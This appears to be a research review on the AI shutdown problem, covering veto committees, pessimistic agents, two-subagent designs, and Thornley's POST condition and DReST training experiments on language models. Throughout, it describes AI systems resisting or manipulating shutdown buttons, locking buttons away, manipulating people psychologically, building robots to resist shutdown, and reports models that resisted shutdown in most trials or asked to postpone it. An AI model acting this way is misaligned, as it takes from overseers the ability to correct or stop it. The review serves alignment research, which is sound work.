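In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should have gaps in their preferences. When its preferences don't settle a choice, such a system could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to settle it. He considers none of these ideal. Asking a human is the most natural option for a cautious system, but he warns that people often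 miss important ethical principles and can make a series of decisions with bad consequences.

He also proved that gaps can't be confined to a single comparison. Philosophers have found sets of plausible principles about which populations are better that, taken together, rank the options in a circle. A system with gaps can avoid the circle by leaving some comparisons open, but it has to leave at least two open. If it left only one open, the remaining comparisons would form a chain between the two unranked options, and transitivity would rank them.

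### When no member objects

Even a committee with a sensible status quo and independent judgement can't protect something that none of its members values. If the farm's AI has one member for crop yields and one for wildlife, both may approve a spray that makes the neighbours ill. The designer could add a member for human health, but only after thinking of it.

The same difficulty arises if a designer adds a member that vetoes any plan to disable the off switch, hoping that the other members' goals will then not matter. Somebody still has to give that member the right goal, which must cover indirect as well as direct ways of avoiding shutdown. A proposal discussed in the next section instead uses two subagents with opposite preferences about shutdown.

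Members can also agree on something dangerous because it is useful to all of them. Extra computing power might help with both crops and wildlife, so neither member would have a reason to refuse it. Eckersley conjectured, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. A committee whose members would all do better with control of the farm is a possible counterexample. Members might also stop vetoing each other's projects if, as *Why Not Subagents?* argues, they can make deals that leave them all better off.

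### Pessimism about unprecedented events

One response to the problem of missing members is to include so many that nobody has to think of each danger in advance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, do this with world models. Their agent is an idealized learner that receives a numerical reward at each step and begins with a vast collection of possible models of its environment, each with some probability. At every step it goes through the following procedure:

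1. It updates the probabilities on everything it has observed, then takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 95 percent.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and it picks the plan whose lowest figure is highest.
3. It lets a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe, choose the action if even the best plan has a worst case of zero. It also does so, with some randomness, when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

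A pessimistic agent differs from a committee whose members each hold a veto. Suppose one model predicts a reward of 0.2 for carrying on as before and 0.5 for a new plan, while another predicts 0.8 and 0.7. The committee rejects the plan because the second model predicts a loss. The pessimistic agent accepts it because the worst case rises from 0.2 to 0.5. It can therefore leave a bad status quo more easily. But comparing worst cases requires all members to use one scale. World models that predict the same reward signal share a scale, whereas utility functions that represent different values have no common unit.

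The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, for example the release of a particular toxin, one of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes beforehand can distinguish this model from the truth. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it keeps the model in its set, so its worst-case reward for releasing the toxin is zero. The agent then prefers some other plan or asks the mentor. The designers never have to describe the toxin or even know that it could exist.

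The guarantee can be written as a simple bound. Let β be the level of pessimism and w the probability that the agent initially gave to the model in which the event ends all reward. The chance that the agent never causes the event for the first time is then at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

If w is 0.01, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, since the bound is below zero, but a β of 0.999 guarantees at least 90 percent. Less probable suspicions need a higher β for the same guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start, which would raise the probability of models that fit the evidence.

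The argument also applies to good events. If the model in which curing a disease ends all reward starts with the same probability as the model about the toxin, the agent will probably leave the first cure to its mentor too. Vetoing everything unprecedented is cautious, but it rules out much of what people want from advanced AI.

A pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, and that the probability of it asking the mentor falls towards zero. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually takes the better action more than half the time. But because the agent asks less and less often, it eventually has almost no human oversight, and its safety then depends only on its pessimism.

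The proofs assume that the true model is somewhere in the collection, which rules out the worst kind of shared error. The performance results hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. Nobody can run the agent on a realistic problem, because the calculation is feasible only for very simple collections of models. Cohen and Hutter also cite some evidence against too much pessimism, from 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which assuming the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

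### When an AI defers to a person

Benavoli and colleagues study an AI whose only aim is to satisfy a human's preferences, which it must learn from the human's choices. Their setup includes an explicit status quo and a recommendation from the AI. The AI can implement the recommendation, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then either allows the recommendation or switches the AI off.

Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes is never worse than the alternatives, but if she does make mistakes, an AI that is certain about her preferences will never defer. Suppose the recommendation is worth 10 to her, the status quo is worth 6, and she picks the better option 90 percent of the time. Acting gives 10 and deferring gives an average of 9.6, so an AI that knows these values overrides her. If the AI instead thinks the recommendation is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, acting is worth 5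 on average, keeping the status quo 6, and deferring 7.5, so the AI leaves the decision to her.

Here, an AI defers to a human only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences, and even then it won't defer if the human errs often enough. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices to learn from, an AI that kept only its single best guess about those preferences never deferred. Three versions that tracked their uncertainty in different ways deferred in some cases.

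The paper's case for incomplete preferences concerns the human's preferences. A person with two values who must always choose between options will sometimes reverse her choices and seem unreliable, so an AI that is certain of its estimate of her preferences will stop deferring to her. If she can instead report that two options are incomparable, and she makes no errors, deferring is again never a dominated choice. When options are incomparable, the AI takes no action, much like a committee whose members each have a veto. This supports giving an AI a model of human values that allows options to be incomparable. It doesn't show that an AI whose parts can veto each other will defer, since an AI that is certain about the preferences of a fallible person still won't defer to her.

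For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues instead rank actions first by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and consider the task only in a tie. A finite bonus for obeying can be outweighed: if obeying is worth 100 points and each task up to 10, the AI could score higher by disobeying when that lets it finish more than ten further tasks. With an infinite bonus, every obedient action would have an infinite total, so the AI couldn't tell a good task from a poor one.

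This ranking has no gaps, so the preferences are complete, but they violate the continuity axiom. The obedience layer acts as a single absolute veto over everything else the AI might want to do.

Absolute priorities work badly when consequences are uncertain. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so an AI whose top rule is never to kill might refuse to drive to get coffee. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the AI to stop. But their model treats the instruction as given and leaves out time. Their proof therefore doesn't cover an AI that could give something up today to influence whether someone presses the shutdown button tomorrow.

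## Could two bargaining subagents make an AI accept shutdown?

An AI that foresees a shutdown instruction can try to prevent it or provoke it. The theorems in *The Shutdown Problem* suggest that agents meeting innocuous-looking conditions will often do one of these, even when they must give something up to do it. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) try to remove the motive by building the AI from two subagents that can each veto a plan and that reason about the shutdown button in an unusual way.

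Wentworth and Lorell work on a toy problem that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out in 2015. The AI acts once, someone then presses a shutdown button or leaves it alone, and the AI sees which and acts again. The AI should respond to the button without manipulating it, and any AI it builds should do the same. MIRI's researchers had struggled to meet all these requirements at once. Wentworth and Lorell claim only to have found a way past that barrier, and they argue for it informally, without proofs or experiments.

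### A button that nothing can influence

The design works like this:

1. The designer writes two utility functions, u₁ for the task and u₂ for shutting down. Nobody knows how to write either one, but MIRI's toy problem makes the same assumption.
2. The AI contains one subagent for each function. If either vetoes an action, the AI takes a default action that the designer chose beforehand.
3. The subagents can negotiate and sign binding contracts.
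4. Each subagent judges plans as though something outside the universe will set the button. The task subagent treats it as unpressed, and the shutdown subagent treats it as pressed.

In symbols, the two subagents maximize:

- Task subagent: E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations]
- Shutdown subagent: E[u₂ | do(button = pressed), observations]

The "do" comes from the mathematics of cause and effect and means setting something by hand. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing its needle down with a finger is not. Likewise, when the button is set by hand, its state no longer depends on anything that normally affects it, including the AI's actions.

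Suppose an AI runs some greenhouses and there is an even chance that someone will press its shutdown button. On u₁ it scores 0.9 if it finishes the season and 0.6 if it stops halfway. It could spend part of its budget on locking the button away, which guarantees a score of 0.8. An ordinary maximizer compares 0.8 with an average of 0.75 and locks the button away. The task subagent treats the button as unpressed whatever happens, so it compares 0.8 with 0.9 and leaves the button alone. The shutdown subagent already takes a press for granted, so it has no reason to spend resources on causing one.

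Planning only for the worlds in which nobody presses the button doesn't work. MIRI considered an agent that had accurate beliefs about the button but a utility function that made it act as though a press were impossible. Such an agent would wire the button to go off whenever something went badly, because it would then plan as though nothing could go badly. Under the "do" rule, by contrast, the AI acts as though the wire has no effect.

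A commenter on the proposal described a lottery that seemed to revive the problem. It has three equally likely outcomes: someone presses the button, nobody does, or the AI wins control of the button. The first two are worth 0 to both subagents, and winning is worth 6 to the task subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. Suppose each subagent averages only over the cases in which the button ends up the way it expects. If the AI plans to press the button after winning, the task subagent's average is 0 and the shutdown subagent's is −3. If it plans to leave the button unpressed, the averages rise to 3 and 0, so both subagents vote for that plan.

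Wentworth replied that this calculation uses ordinary conditioning. With "do", each subagent averages over all three cases and holds the button fixed in each, so the plan changes neither average. The commenter accepted this answer.

### What the subagents would agree to

Wentworth and Lorell claim that each subagent will trade away all its influence in the case it treats as impossible, in return for full control in the other case. The task subagent acts as though nobody will press the button, so it expects to lose nothing by promising the shutdown subagent full control after a press. The shutdown subagent acts as though a press is certain, so it promises the task subagent full control if there is no press. The AI then pursues u₂ if someone presses the button and u₁ if nobody does, as the designer wants. This follows if contracts bind, both subagents reason well, and the default action isn't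 already the best outcome for either of them.

The bet is also why they need the counterfactual device as well as the vetoes. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth warns that an agent with a preference gap between pressed and unpressed outcomes may commit in advance to deals under which it causes some presses and prevents others. Subagents that act as though nothing can affect whether the button is pressed have no reason to make such deals.

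Their claim about child agents rests on the veto, which requires whatever the AI does before the button is set to be at least as good as the default for both subagents. If the greenhouse AI built a successor that only cared about the harvest, the successor would keep working after a press, so the shutdown subagent would presumably (their word) veto it. But a child that ignores the button passes if it does no worse than the default on u₂, so u₂ has to count a child that keeps running as a failed shutdown.

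Wentworth confirmed to a commenter that the shutdown subagent wouldn't veto removing the button, since it expects the button to be pressed regardless. The only safeguard is that the task subagent has no incentive to remove it. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident in their claim that the AI won't manipulate the button, because bets with outsiders who reason normally might create an incentive to do so.

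The proposal leaves several parts of the design open, including the default. Doing nothing is the obvious choice, but a subagent that wants shutdown may be satisfied with that and veto everything else. The designer therefore needs a u₂ that some action satisfies better than doing nothing. For the greenhouses, u₂ might reward closing the valves and handing the controls to a person.

Thornley raised a related worry about investment. Suppose the default scores 0 at every step, while investing scores −1 now and 10 at every later step. A subagent that expects shutdown at the second step sees only the loss, so it vetoes the investment. Wentworth replied that the shutdown subagent has its own utility function, which needn't count the loss. That is correct, but it makes the proposal depend even more on a function nobody has written.

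How to divide bargaining power between the subagents is also unsettled. Many plans can be better than the default for both subagents. Wentworth and Lorell would give the task subagent most of the influence over which of these plans the AI picks, so that people can watch the AI pursue the task while keeping the option to shut it down. One commenter doubted that a designer can allocate power among subagents that all hold a real veto, since any of them could threaten to block everything until it gets an equal share. The commenter suggested vetoes that sometimes fail, or giving subagents beliefs that make threats look unwise, but found problems with both.

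Another asked why the design needs subagents, since a single agent could accept only plans that beat the default on both expected utilities. That would remove the threats, but the designer would still need a rule for choosing among the plans that pass.

If people can press the button at any time, the proposal needs one shutdown subagent for each possible moment, plus one subagent for the case where nobody presses it. An AI that checks its button every hour for a year would have 8,761 subagents. If each shutdown subagent independently vetoed one good action in a thousand by mistake, only about one good action in 6,400 would pass. A commenter defending the idea pointed out that subagents for neighbouring moments would be nearly identical, so their errors would not be independent. But Wentworth and Lorell also want to extend the method to richer instructions, with a subagent for every possible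 sequence, and ten yes-or-no instructions already make 1,024 sequences.

### Bargaining without the device

*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024) uses Nash's rule for the missing negotiation and leaves out the counterfactual device. As before, the AI acts, observes whether the button has been pressed, and acts again. The task utility ignores the button. The shutdown utility is high if the AI shuts down after a press, low if it doesn't, and in between if nobody presses the button. The combined agent maximizes the expected value of the task utility multiplied by the shutdown utility.

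This agent obeys the button. If the low value is 0, ignoring a press makes the product 0, however well the task goes. Shutting down gives a higher product as long as the high value is above 0 and the task utility doesn't fall to 0 when the AI stops.

But the agent also tries to influence the button. Take the greenhouse AI again, with the high value at 1 and the low value at 0. Suppose it can now spend part of its budget to guarantee that the button is pressed or that it isn't. Spending the money lowers its task score from 0.9 to 0.8 if it keeps running and from 0.6 to 0.5 if it stops.

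| Middle value | Product if pressed | Product if not pressed | Average if it leaves the button alone | Best result from controlling the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.50, by causing a press |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80, by preventing a press |

A.H. shows that this happens whenever the two products differ. If the product is higher after a press, some conceivable action makes the task go worse but raises the chance of a press enough to be worth it. If the product is lower, the reverse holds. In this example, a middle value of two-thirds makes the products equal, which removes the motive. But a different first action, leading to task scores of 0.8 and 0.5, would need a middle value of 0.625, so no single value works for every action.

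The formula differs from Nash bargaining in the order of its steps. A.H. multiplies the utilities within each outcome and then averages, which makes the combined agent an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Nash's rule, applied to uncertain prospects, averages each party's utility first and then multiplies. Switching to Nash's rule wouldn't fix the problem, because with a middle value of 0.6, the product of the two averages is highest when the chance of a press is 75 percent, so the agent would push the odds towards that figure.

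Wentworth replied that this analysis mainly lacks the "do" operations, which remove the incentive to manipulate the button. A.H. had already noted the difference and did not present the result as a refutation. The greenhouse numbers support Wentworth's point. With the "do" operations, spending money on the button lowers the task subagent's score from 0.9 to 0.8 and gains the shutdown subagent nothing, so the AI saves the money. The vetoes and contracts matter for child agents and for what happens after a press, but Nash bargaining alone does not remove the motive to manipulate the button.

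### Bad bets and locked vaults

The device works by making the AI act on false beliefs, and Jessica Taylor had already examined the consequences in *Two Problems with Causal Counterfactual Utility Indifference*. Her version is a single agent that maximizes a weighted sum of the same two quantities:

q · E[u₁ | do(unpressed)] + (1 − q) · E[u₂ | do(pressed)]

Wentworth suspects that his subagents would also combine into some sort of maximizer, and that the probability it appears to assign to the button being pressed would mostly reflect the subagents' bargaining power. If so, Taylor's problems probably carry over.

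One problem is that the AI acts as though the button's state doesn't depend on whether anyone pushes it. Suppose an operator is equally likely to push the button or not, and an outsider offers a bet in which the AI wins $12 if the button's state doesn't match what the operator did and loses $10 if it matches. The task subagent assumes the button is unpressed and the shutdown subagent assumes it is pressed, so each expects a mismatch half the time. Both value the bet at $1 on average, but with a working button the AI loses $10 almost every time.

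Wentworth doesn't consider this fatal, because he expects an AI that accepts correction to be inefficient in some ways. His first idea for a fix is to add a third subagent that reasons normally and cares only about making money on the AI's internal bets, which would pull the AI's probabilities back towards the truth. He had no argument either way on whether this would bring back the motive to influence the button. Thornley doubts that designers can keep subagents so badly mistaken, or stop the mistake from spreading to their other beliefs, and Wentworth agreed that this is a drawback.

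Taylor's other problem is that people who push the button and see it fail would try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. The AI gives real weight to worlds where the button stays up however hard anyone pushes, so it has a reason to prevent that resistance in advance, perhaps by manipulating people psychologically. The task subagent in Wentworth and Lorell's design has the same reason. The shutdown subagent has no obvious reason to veto such plans, because it plans for a world where the button has worked.

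The commenter who proposed the lottery also pointed out that the AI might put the button in a guarded vault with no humans nearby. Both subagents have staked everything on the button, so they want an accurate reading of it, and people might cut the wires or block the camera. Wentworth had used the same desire for accuracy to argue that the AI would protect the signal from the button and pass it on to any copies of itself. That argument covers the link between the button and the AI, but not the link between people and the button. *Stop Button: Towards a Causal Solution*, an earlier and similar proposal, met the same kind of objection. A commenter there imagined the AI locking the doors to its shutdown button while people tried to reach it, because the AI cared only about wishes for shutdown that came from an outside intervention.

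The AI can also harm people without touching the button. If the greenhouse AI drained a town's water supply, the task subagent would gain, and the shutdown subagent would object only if u₂ counted the damage. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their AI wouldn't particularly care if its actions killed the operators as a side effect. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) sets a stricter standard, shutdown instructability, which implies that the AI shuts down appropriately and avoids harming its user, and that people keep their autonomy. Thornley's remedy, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), avoids false beliefs about the button by training the AI to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length.

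## Can an AI be trained to have no preference about when it is shut down?

Thornley's proposal responds to his own theorems about an agent that can influence its shutdown button. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, such an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley assumes six things about it:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
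- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers higher chances of better results.
- Moving probability between equally good results makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose later.
- It cares about what it gets by tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

An agent like this that expects to do better with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press. If it expects to do better after a press, it will try to cause one. Under the theorem, an agent can leave the button alone only if it has no preference either way.

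Another theorem suggests that agents with complete preferences will rarely be in that position. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between shutting down today with $100 earned and shutting down tomorrow with $150 earned. If it finds a way to earn one more dollar tomorrow, it prefers tomorrow and has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it can earn the extra dollar today, it has a reason to press the button itself. Thornley drops completeness because an agent with a preference gap between the two days needn't come to prefer either one when a dollar is added.

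One could instead drop the assumption that the agent doesn't mind tampering. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked, and an AI might likewise defer to a request against its other wishes. Thornley favours training AIs to be averse to resisting shutdown but doubts that the training will be reliable, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, an AI that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by doing good work isn't. It is much easier to check when an AI shuts down. He therefore offers his proposal as a further safeguard in case an AI turns out to have bad goals and a weak aversion to resisting.

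### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters until it shuts down. Thornley wants agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

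Suppose an AI earns money for its user, and these are the possible trajectories:

| | Shuts down after one day | Shuts down after two days |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Earns $3 | Earns $9 |
| Worse | Earns $1 | Earns $5 |

An AI that satisfies POST always takes $3 over $1 if both trajectories last one day, and $9 over $5 if both last two. Between a one-day trajectory and a two-day one, it chooses at random, even if the choice is between $1 and $9. As with the pizza committee, no single utility function fits these choices.

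Here "preference" refers only to behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it reliably picks X, and lacks a preference between them if it sometimes picks X and sometimes Y. Thornley does not use the veto committee's rule of keeping the status quo, because some choices have no obvious status quo.

### From random choice to neutrality

Thornley argues that a competent AI in the real world never chooses between a trajectory that is certain to be short and one that is certain to be long. Whatever it does, it might shut down after an hour, a day or a year, and resisting shutdown only changes the probabilities. A competent AI would not give any possible shutdown time a probability of zero, because no later evidence could then convince it that shutdown would come at that time. So even if an AI would choose at random between long and short trajectories, it doesn't follow that it would resist shutdown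 about half the time.

The argument from POST to accepting shutdown then has four steps:

1. With three further conditions, POST extends to gambles. The agent has preferences only between gambles that give some chance to exactly the same set of lengths.
2. A competent agent that has no preference between several results won't pay to change their odds. Someone happy to let a wheel pick their ice-cream flavour won't slip the seller a dollar to bias the spin.
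3. The agent therefore never pays to shift probability from one trajectory length to another. Thornley calls this Neutrality.
4. Resisting shutdown almost always costs time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals, so a neutral agent almost never resists.

More exactly, take two actions that leave the same shutdown times possible. If one gives a result at least as good for every shutdown time, and better for some, a neutral agent chooses it whatever the probabilities are. Thornley illustrates this with a misaligned AI that wants only paperclips:

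| | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Chance of shutting down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An expected-utility maximizer resists shutdown, because its expected utility is 1.8 if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because it then gets one more paperclip whether it shuts down early or late.

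Neutrality doesn't settle cases where one action is better for early shutdown and another for late shutdown. Suppose the money-making AI can earn $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Let u₁ be the expected utility of an action if the agent shuts down at the earliest possible time, u₂ its expected utility at the next, and so on, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities of those times. The two kinds of agent then score an action like this:

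- Expected-utility maximizer: p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …
- Neutrality+: u₁ + u₂ + …

Taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2, while investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the AI invests.

Besides POST, the derivation requires the agent's preferences among trajectories of the same length to satisfy the four standard axioms. Its preferences across lengths must be transitive and satisfy a weak form of independence. The utilities for different lengths also need a common scale, which trainers can set by teaching the agent to be indifferent between certain gambles. If trainers make an extra dollar in a short trajectory count only as much as an extra cent in a long one, the agent will plan as though early shutdown were unlikely.

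Thornley compares such an AI to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. That person would still save and plan, but wouldn't pay for a bodyguard. Unlike Wentworth and Lorell's subagents, the AI doesn't have to reason as though its actions can't affect the button. It can know exactly how to prevent a press and still be unwilling to give up anything to do so.

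Once the AI is deployed, it chooses only between gambles with the same possible lengths, and under Neutrality+ its preferences between those are complete. The gaps in its preferences matter in training, where it learns to choose at random between lengths. Some researchers expect an agent to fill such gaps by itself. A later section discusses this claim and Petersen's answer to it.

### How DReST rewards variety

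Ordinary training won't produce random choice, because if one option earns more reward, the agent learns to pick it every time. Thornley and his co-authors therefore use a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same environment many times in a row and can't see or remember which lengths it chose before. Its reward shrinks each time it repeats a length.

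Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the formula for a gridworld, a small board on which the agent collects coins before it shuts down:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin collected, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of that length. Dividing by m keeps a long trajectory from earning more than a short one just because it offers more coins. In the discount, λ is between 0 and 1, i counts the rounds, k is the number of available lengths, and a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length.

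Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects the best coins for the length it has chosen. If it picks the same length in all 32 rounds, it earns about 15.9. If it picks at random with equal odds each round, it earns about 32.7 on average. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, about 32.9, but the agent can't remember its last choice, so picking at random with equal odds is the best it can do. The 2025 paper that introduced DReST proves that, in general, any policy with the highest expected reward over more than one round chooses evenly among the lengths and does as well as possible within each one.

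### Gridworld agents

The 2025 experiments trained each agent on a single gridworld, using a simple learning method that stores its choices in a table. Thornley reports that DReST worked well there, but those tests couldn't show whether the results would hold in unfamiliar situations.

Cullen and colleagues tested that with neural-network agents in gridworlds up to five squares wide, each containing a button that delayed shutdown. The agents trained on 976 gridworlds and were tested on 200 new ones. The researchers used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins.

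They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if the agent always picks the same length and 1 if it flips a fair coin between two. The ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, about what an agent would score if it picked one length 79 percent of the time. They measured usefulness by the share of the coins available at the chosen length that the agent collected. DReST agents scored 0.74 with both algorithms, while ordinary agents scored 0.67 with PPO and 0.64 with A2C. The ordinary agents had been more useful on the training gridworlds, and the researchers suspect that randomness kept the DReST agents from memorizing them.

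This measure of usefulness does not count what the agent gives up by choosing a short trajectory. In one gridworld, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown time, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. An agent that never presses the button and always takes the smaller coin gets a perfect usefulness score. A perfectly neutral and useful agent collects 3 on average, and an ordinary maximizer collects 4.

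Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance. Thornley expects this performance loss to disappear in deployment, where the agent can't directly choose its trajectory length. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet tested this.

Whether the tax is justified also depends on how often AIs would resist shutdown without the training, and Thorstad considers the evidence of resistance thin. In the study he examines most closely, three of thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. Asking the models to comply cut the rate to 0 percent in one, 2 percent in another and 72 percent in the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining to them how or why to shut down.

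### Language models

In April 2026 Cullen and colleagues reported that DReST had made a small language model almost perfectly neutral. That October they announced that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their language-model results. They reran the experiments on four larger models, randomizing the order of the options and letting the models reason briefly before each answer. The new results, in the updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, deserve more weight than the April result.

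Each of the 2,048 training prompts described a task, such as analysing data for an economist, and let the model choose when to shut down and, in most cases, how well to do the work. DReST rewarded the models for choosing the better work and for varying the shutdown time. On new kinds of task, all four models almost always chose the better work for the shutdown time they had picked, and their choices of shutdown time became much more random.

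The harder test was whether the models would also become neutral without being trained on it directly. In one prompt, the model had to summarize a legal case. It had a 65 percent chance of being shut down early, when its summary would score 3, and a 35 percent chance of being shut down late, when its summary would score 9. It could spend time on a script that cut the chance of early shutdown to 25 percent but lowered both scores by 2. The script raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent maximizing expected score would write it. A neutral agent wouldn't, because the script makes the summary worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

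In another version of the experiment, influencing shutdown raised the expected score only a little. In each cell, the figure before the slash is for models trained with the ordinary reward, and the figure after it is for DReST models.

| Model | Neutrality in choosing a length | Paid to influence shutdown | Paid to influence shutdown for a small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 / 0.80 | 87% / 68% | 71% / 45% |
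| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 / 0.76 | 98% / 93% | 91% / 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 / 0.65 | 86% / 66% | 76% / 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 / 0.88 | 94% / 75% | 93% / 71% |

With only eight answers per prompt, a fair coin would score about 0.90 on neutrality, so gpt-oss-20b came close to the maximum. However, it gave something up to influence its shutdown three times out of four, which a fully neutral agent would never do. DReST taught the models most of the behavior it rewards directly, but only part of the behavior that is supposed to follow from it. The models may lack one of the other conditions in Thornley's proof, or they may satisfy POST only on prompts that resemble their training.

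Part of the drop could come from DReST making the models' answers more random in general, but the controls are evidence against this. The DReST models still influenced shutdown at least 95 percent of the time when that improved their score for some shutdown time and worsened it for none. They did so only 3 to 8 percent of the time when it lowered both their expected score and their score for each time. Added randomness also can't push a rate from well above 50 percent to below it, as happened with Qwen and Granite when the gain was small. The comparison is incomplete, though, because the researchers found no way to make an untrained model equally random.

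### Is it really a preference?

Under Thornley's definition, an agent that chooses at random between lengths has no preference between them, whatever happens inside it. But a language model could learn to vary its answers to questions about shutdown times and still work towards staying on when nobody asks. The tests can't rule this out, because each one spelled out the options and their odds. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that work on real computer tasks.

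The results also don't show whether the property would survive in much more capable systems. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than good values, because it is simple and trainers can reward it accurately. The researchers acknowledge that training an AI to satisfy POST robustly might be as hard as aligning the AI with human preferences, in which case POST would be a poor failsafe. They haven't yet compared how hard the two are.

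### Neutrality is not obedience

Even a perfectly neutral AI could do things its operators would hate. In one of Thornley's cases, an AI can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, but stealing almost guarantees that someone will shut the AI down before it earns another $100. On average, working is worth $100 and stealing is worth $3. The neutral AI still steals, because stealing pays a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that the AI won't resist when people shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This reply works if people notice the theft, but it is weaker when the harm can't be undone.

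A neutral AI might sometimes resist, too. In a variation on the paperclip case, the AI reasons that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful, and a powerful AI could make 10 paperclips in a long trajectory instead of 2. Resisting is worse if shutdown comes early but better if it comes late. Neutrality doesn't determine the choice, and Neutrality+ favours resisting by 10 to 4 if both lengths count equally. Thornley answers that surviving after hardly trying would be even stronger evidence of power, so the AI would resist so weakly that it would almost certainly fail.

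The AI can also act before it learns how things will go. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether it can earn an extra $3 late in its life, and it can build a robot now that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if the toss goes well. If the robot is free, the AI builds it, because its average earnings in long trajectories rise from $2.50 to $3.33 and its earnings in short ones don't change. This behaviour violates the independence axiom as well as completeness. Thornley points out that building the robot costs something, and the AI won't build it if it costs $1. But if the AI weights long and short trajectories equally, it will still build the robot for anything under about 42 cents. So the protection against this kind of resistance depends on people making such commitments expensive.

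Neutrality leaves other gaps. An AI might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient site, so Thornley would give it several separate shutdown mechanisms. It might also create other AIs to help with its work. Perfect copies would be neutral too, but *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that POST alone doesn't guarantee that a new kind of helper would be. A neutral AI would also use no resources to keep an intruder away from its button, since that would only change when it shuts down. It could still take care crossing a road, because a trajectory's length depends on when the shutdown signal arrives, and being hit by a car isn't a shutdown signal.

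That definition also limits the proofs to what the AI does before the signal arrives, so they don't show that it will then stop. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into records of coding work and gave seven current models a way to check that each request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the source of the tasks. Some kept going after the check had confirmed the request. One model, Kimi K3, asked to postpone its shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

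## Will subagents with vetoes strike deals that turn them into one maximizer?

Veto committees and agents trained to satisfy Thornley's POST condition both depend on their preference gaps staying open. Wentworth's original account of committees overlooked that members could close those gaps by signing contracts with each other. Nate Soares of MIRI argued to Wentworth that a market of utility maximizers would use contracts to turn itself into a single maximizer. Neither pursued the idea for over a year. Then Thornley entered a contest with a shutdown proposal that depended on incomplete preferences, and Wentworth and Lorell wrote up Soares's argument in *Why Not Subagents?*.

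### The pizza contract

The full pizza example has five toppings:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get a few chances to swap their pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping, and either can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

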